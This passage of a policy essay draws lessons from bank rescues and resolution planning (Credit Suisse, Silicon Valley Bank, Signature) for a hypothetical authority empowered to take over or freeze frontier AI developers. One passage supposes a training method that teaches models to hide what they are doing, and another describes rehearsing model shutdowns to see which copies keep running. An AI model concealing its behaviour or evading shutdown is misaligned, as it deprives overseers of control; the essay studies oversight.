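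It also helped that few local voters lost money in two of the cases, because a Russian bank owned Sberbank Europe and an American bank that had already failed owned the British subsidiary. Banco Popular, however, had many ordinary Spanish shareholders, some of whom spent years challenging the sale in court.

### Zhang's argument

Zhang thinks the 2023 rescues showed that the American regime cannot stop a panic that affects the whole system, because it deals with one firm at a time. Zhang compares this to saving one or two houses when the neighbourhood is on fire. In 1933, President Roosevelt restored confidence by closing every bank and having examiners check them before they reopened, and Congress created deposit insurance the same year. In 2008, loans to individual firms did less to calm the panic than programmes that supported whole markets. In 2023, the Federal Reserve again offered loans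 to the whole banking system.

Rescuing a single firm can work if its problems are specific to that firm. Zhang's examples include Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that nearly collapsed in 1984 after making risky oil and gas loans. The case is better evidence for the distinction between firm-specific and wider problems than for resolution, since the FDIC protected all the bank's depositors and creditors.

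Officials may not know whether a bank's problems are its own or shared by other banks. Silicon Valley Bank looked unusual because it had many uninsured deposits and more than 40% of its assets in securities that were losing value. But rising interest rates had reduced the value of other banks' bonds too, and runs soon began elsewhere.

The second fault is that officials are too afraid of making a serious mistake to try an untested tool in a panic, especially while rich investors are calling for a rescue. On the Friday Silicon Valley Bank closed, David Sacks, who later ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, demanded on X that the government announce that all the bank's depositors would be safe.

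As a remedy, Zhang proposes that regulators practise on firms that are "almost too big to fail". Congress would lower the regime's threshold from $250 billion of assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would bring in at least 85 bank holding companies. Practising on firms below about $10 billion would prove little, because the FDIC already closes small banks routinely and nobody expects the government to rescue them. With a threshold of $100 billion, only 34 companies would qualify, so regulators would get few chances to practise.

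The best evidence that practice helps comes from the Federal Reserve. It took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes during the 2008 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months in 2020 because it could copy earlier ones.

Besides lowering the threshold, Congress would have to relax Title II's requirement of a finding that the firm's failure would seriously harm financial stability. That finding would be hard to make for a $25 billion company in calm times. Even then, chances to practise might be rare. No American bank with more than $25 billion of assets failed between the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act and March 2023. The broker MF Global, which went bankrupt in 2011 with about $41 billion of assets, might have been one of the few chances.

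### Did preparation help anyway?

The FSB was much more favourable in October 2023, concluding that the international framework was sound because it had given Swiss officials a workable alternative to the merger. FINMA said it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the merger talks had failed. But the FSB was not a neutral judge, because it wrote the framework and consulted the authorities it was assessing. The episode shows that officials could prepare a resolution of Credit Suisse, but nobody knows whether customers would have stayed with the bank that Monday.

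The evidence that preparation helped is better for the rescue itself. Swiss officials had already drafted a law on state-backed loans to failing banks, which was plainly useful because it let the government introduce the scheme by emergency decree that weekend. Credit Suisse could also produce financial statements for a valuation within five days. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, said in a FINMA report quoted by Swissinfo that planning had given the authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier, though he had an interest in saying so.

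In the United States, the FDIC had templates for creating a bridge bank and a programme for finding executives, which helped it set up two bridge banks quickly. It also put together retention packages for thousands of employees. Officials in the division that led the work told the inspector general that these parts of it had gone notably well.

A workable plan should also give a government more bargaining power with a buyer, because the government can reject a bad deal. The Bank of England's threat to put the British subsidiary into insolvency seems to have given it such power over bidders. The generous terms UBS obtained suggest that it did not expect the Swiss government to reject a deal.

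These benefits have to justify a high cost. Zhang cites an early review by Congress's auditors, which found that some banks spent more than $100 million a year on their plans. The most useful American preparations were much simpler than a long plan for each bank. An AI authority should probably begin with similar tools, such as draft legal orders, a list of replacement executives and standard retention agreements.

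### Why practice is harder to get with AI

Zhang thinks practice cannot fix the Swiss regime, because Switzerland has only one large bank left. In this respect, frontier AI is more like Swiss banking than American banking. An authority could practise some technical tasks on small AI companies that go bankrupt, but closing them would give officials no experience of overruling the managers of a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

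If Zhang is right about fear, officials would respond to an AI crisis with a power they had already used. In the United States, that is an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Such a letter cannot replace managers who refuse to contain a model inside the company, but an official who had never used a takeover law might still send one of these letters and hope it was enough.

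Legislators could make this less likely by giving the authority milder powers that it would use fairly often, such as freezing one model or posting an official at a developer. Officials would then know the company and its managers before they had to decide on a takeover.

Several developers could also face the same danger at once. Suppose four of them adopt the same training method, and testers find that it teaches models to hide what they are doing. Taking over one company would leave three others running similar models. A team of 50 engineers, the rough estimate for a single takeover, could not run all four.

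The authority would need an order that covered every model trained that way, much as the Federal Reserve's lending covered the whole banking system. Such an order would be harder to carry out than a bank guarantee, which calms customers by giving them something they want. Switching off models would cost developers money, and some would resist. The authority would reserve takeovers for those that disobeyed. The order would achieve less if other governments did not issue one too, because foreign developers might keep using the method.

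In the first hours, it might not be clear whether the fault lay in the method or in one company's carelessness. Freezing all the suspect models for a few days while testers checked would be a reasonable first step. This would hurt some developers that had done nothing wrong, but much less than a mistaken takeover would.

All five bank cases ended with another bank buying at least part of the business. Other AI developers could take over a failed developer's hospital customers, and the authority should prepare that sale before a failure. It could not safely sell those developers a dangerous model, so it must also be ready to keep control of part of the company for months. The FSB similarly concluded from the Credit Suisse case that authorities should be prepared to use more than one tool.

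### What exercises can and cannot replace

The FDIC ran several exercises in the year before the 2023 failures, including one on Signature Bank in November 2022. Staff from a single division discussed three questions and concluded that the FDIC would probably liquidate the bank. When Signature failed four months later, the government protected all its depositors and put it into a bridge bank. Staff had also proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank, but the FDIC had not run it.

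The inspector general found other problems that a realistic exercise might have exposed. The FDIC's guides for resolving a large regional bank still contained 35 high-priority gaps. Another division did much of the work in March, and its staff were generally unfamiliar with the guides. The two divisions sometimes duplicated work and sent the failed banks' staff overlapping requests for data. Afterwards, the FDIC decided it needed nine agreements on how the divisions should share the work, six of them new. The inspector general's account draws on the agency's internal reviews, which makes it more reliable than the FSB's earlier praise for the FDIC's well-defined roles.

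In Switzerland, FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) calls for regular exercises with other authorities to simulate faster bank runs and a wider range of crises.

Nobody appears to have published the results of an exercise in which officials took over an AI developer. Published AI exercises have mostly tested other things. In 2024, the organizers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition between governments and AI companies, published lessons from 43 sessions, including how destabilizing a race can be. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, rehearsed AI-related cyber incidents with companies the same year, then published a guide to sharing information.

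An AI authority could rehearse a shutdown more realistically than a bank regulator can. Closing a healthy bank for practice might start a run, but a developer could switch off an old model for an hour at night after warning its customers. The authority's engineers would give the orders on the real systems, and everyone would see which copies kept running. Repeating this at each frontier developer would give the industry some of the routine experience it otherwise lacks.

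A rehearsal would not show how a minister would behave in a real crisis, because nobody risks destroying a valuable company by mistake and no investors are calling to demand a rescue. Organizers could add a little of that pressure by having the real minister take part instead of a deputy, allowing one day instead of 90, and providing test results that experts disagree about. The minister would then have to sign the takeover order or write down the reasons for refusing.

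If the minister refused to sign, officials would learn, while there was still time to act, what evidence or legal protection the minister lacked. They would learn much less from a signature about whether the plan would be used, since Swiss officials had prepared an entire resolution for Credit Suisse and still chose another option.
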